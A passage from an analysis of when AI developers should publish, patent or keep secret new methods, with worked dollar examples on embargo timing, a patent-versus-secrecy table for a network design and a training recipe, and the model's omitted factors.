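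With v = $100 million, d = 1, L = 1 and B = $30 million, waiting costs $33 million a year. The extra profit falls below that after about 13 months, so the developer should publish then. If B is $60 million, it should publish after about five months, close to the six-month embargo reported at Google DeepMind. Publishing at once is justified only if B exceeds about $91 million.

Filing for a patent before publishing may be better than publishing alone if the patent would preserve even a small share of the algorithm's value and would not discourage the outsiders whose help the developer wants.

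The benefits in B compensate the developer for foreign appropriation but do not prevent it.

### Patenting one part and hiding another

AI systems combine many methods, and the developer can choose separately whether to patent, publish or keep secret each one. Cohen and colleagues cite chemical companies that patent some elements of an innovation and keep others secret. Managers they interviewed described companies that use defensive publication for part of an invention and hide the rest. *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) noted that strategy researchers had paid little attention to how companies should combine secrecy and patents.

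Suppose a developer has a new network design that customers can partly infer from the model's speed, and a training recipe that they cannot see. Each adds $100 million a year at first and loses value at a rate of d = 1.

| | Network design | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate L | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share a patent would preserve, q | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| q needed | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Better choice | Patent | Secrecy |

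Patenting the design adds about $4.1 million compared with keeping it secret, but the patent's description may help rivals work out the recipe. If publication raised the recipe's leak rate from 0.2 to 0.5, the developer would lose about $2 million of the recipe's value, but the patent would still be worthwhile. If the description gave the recipe away completely, the loss would be about $10.9 million, more than the patent adds. The developer needs to draft the application so that a skilled engineer can build the design without learning how the company trains it.

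### What the model leaves out

Patents cost money to file, but little compared with the sums in these examples. Litigation costs matter more, especially to small companies. Cohen and colleagues found that smaller firms were more likely to cite the cost of defending a patent in court as a reason not to apply.

Patents in several countries could raise q against a foreign company, particularly one with factories, data centres or customers there. They would also add costs, and the owner would have to win in each country's courts. They would do little against a state that uses the method in secret.

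The model assumes that a patent application discloses the whole method, although an applicant can keep some details back. If a rival still needs a year to make the method work after reading the patent, the developer loses less from disclosure than the formula implies. On the other hand, the model assumes that the patent protects the method from the day the application is published, although the owner cannot sue until the patent is granted.

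It also leaves out two considerations that favour patenting. Another team might patent a method the developer has kept secret, and the developer can use patents as bargaining chips.

The most useful option left out so far is to apply for a patent, wait almost 18 months, and withdraw the application only if the method is still secret. In the example with the American laboratory, this is worth $3.9 million after 18 months, compared with $2.4 million for always patenting and $2.0 million for always keeping the secret. But the developer has to know whether the method has leaked, and it gets no warning if a rival uses the method quietly in its own data centre.
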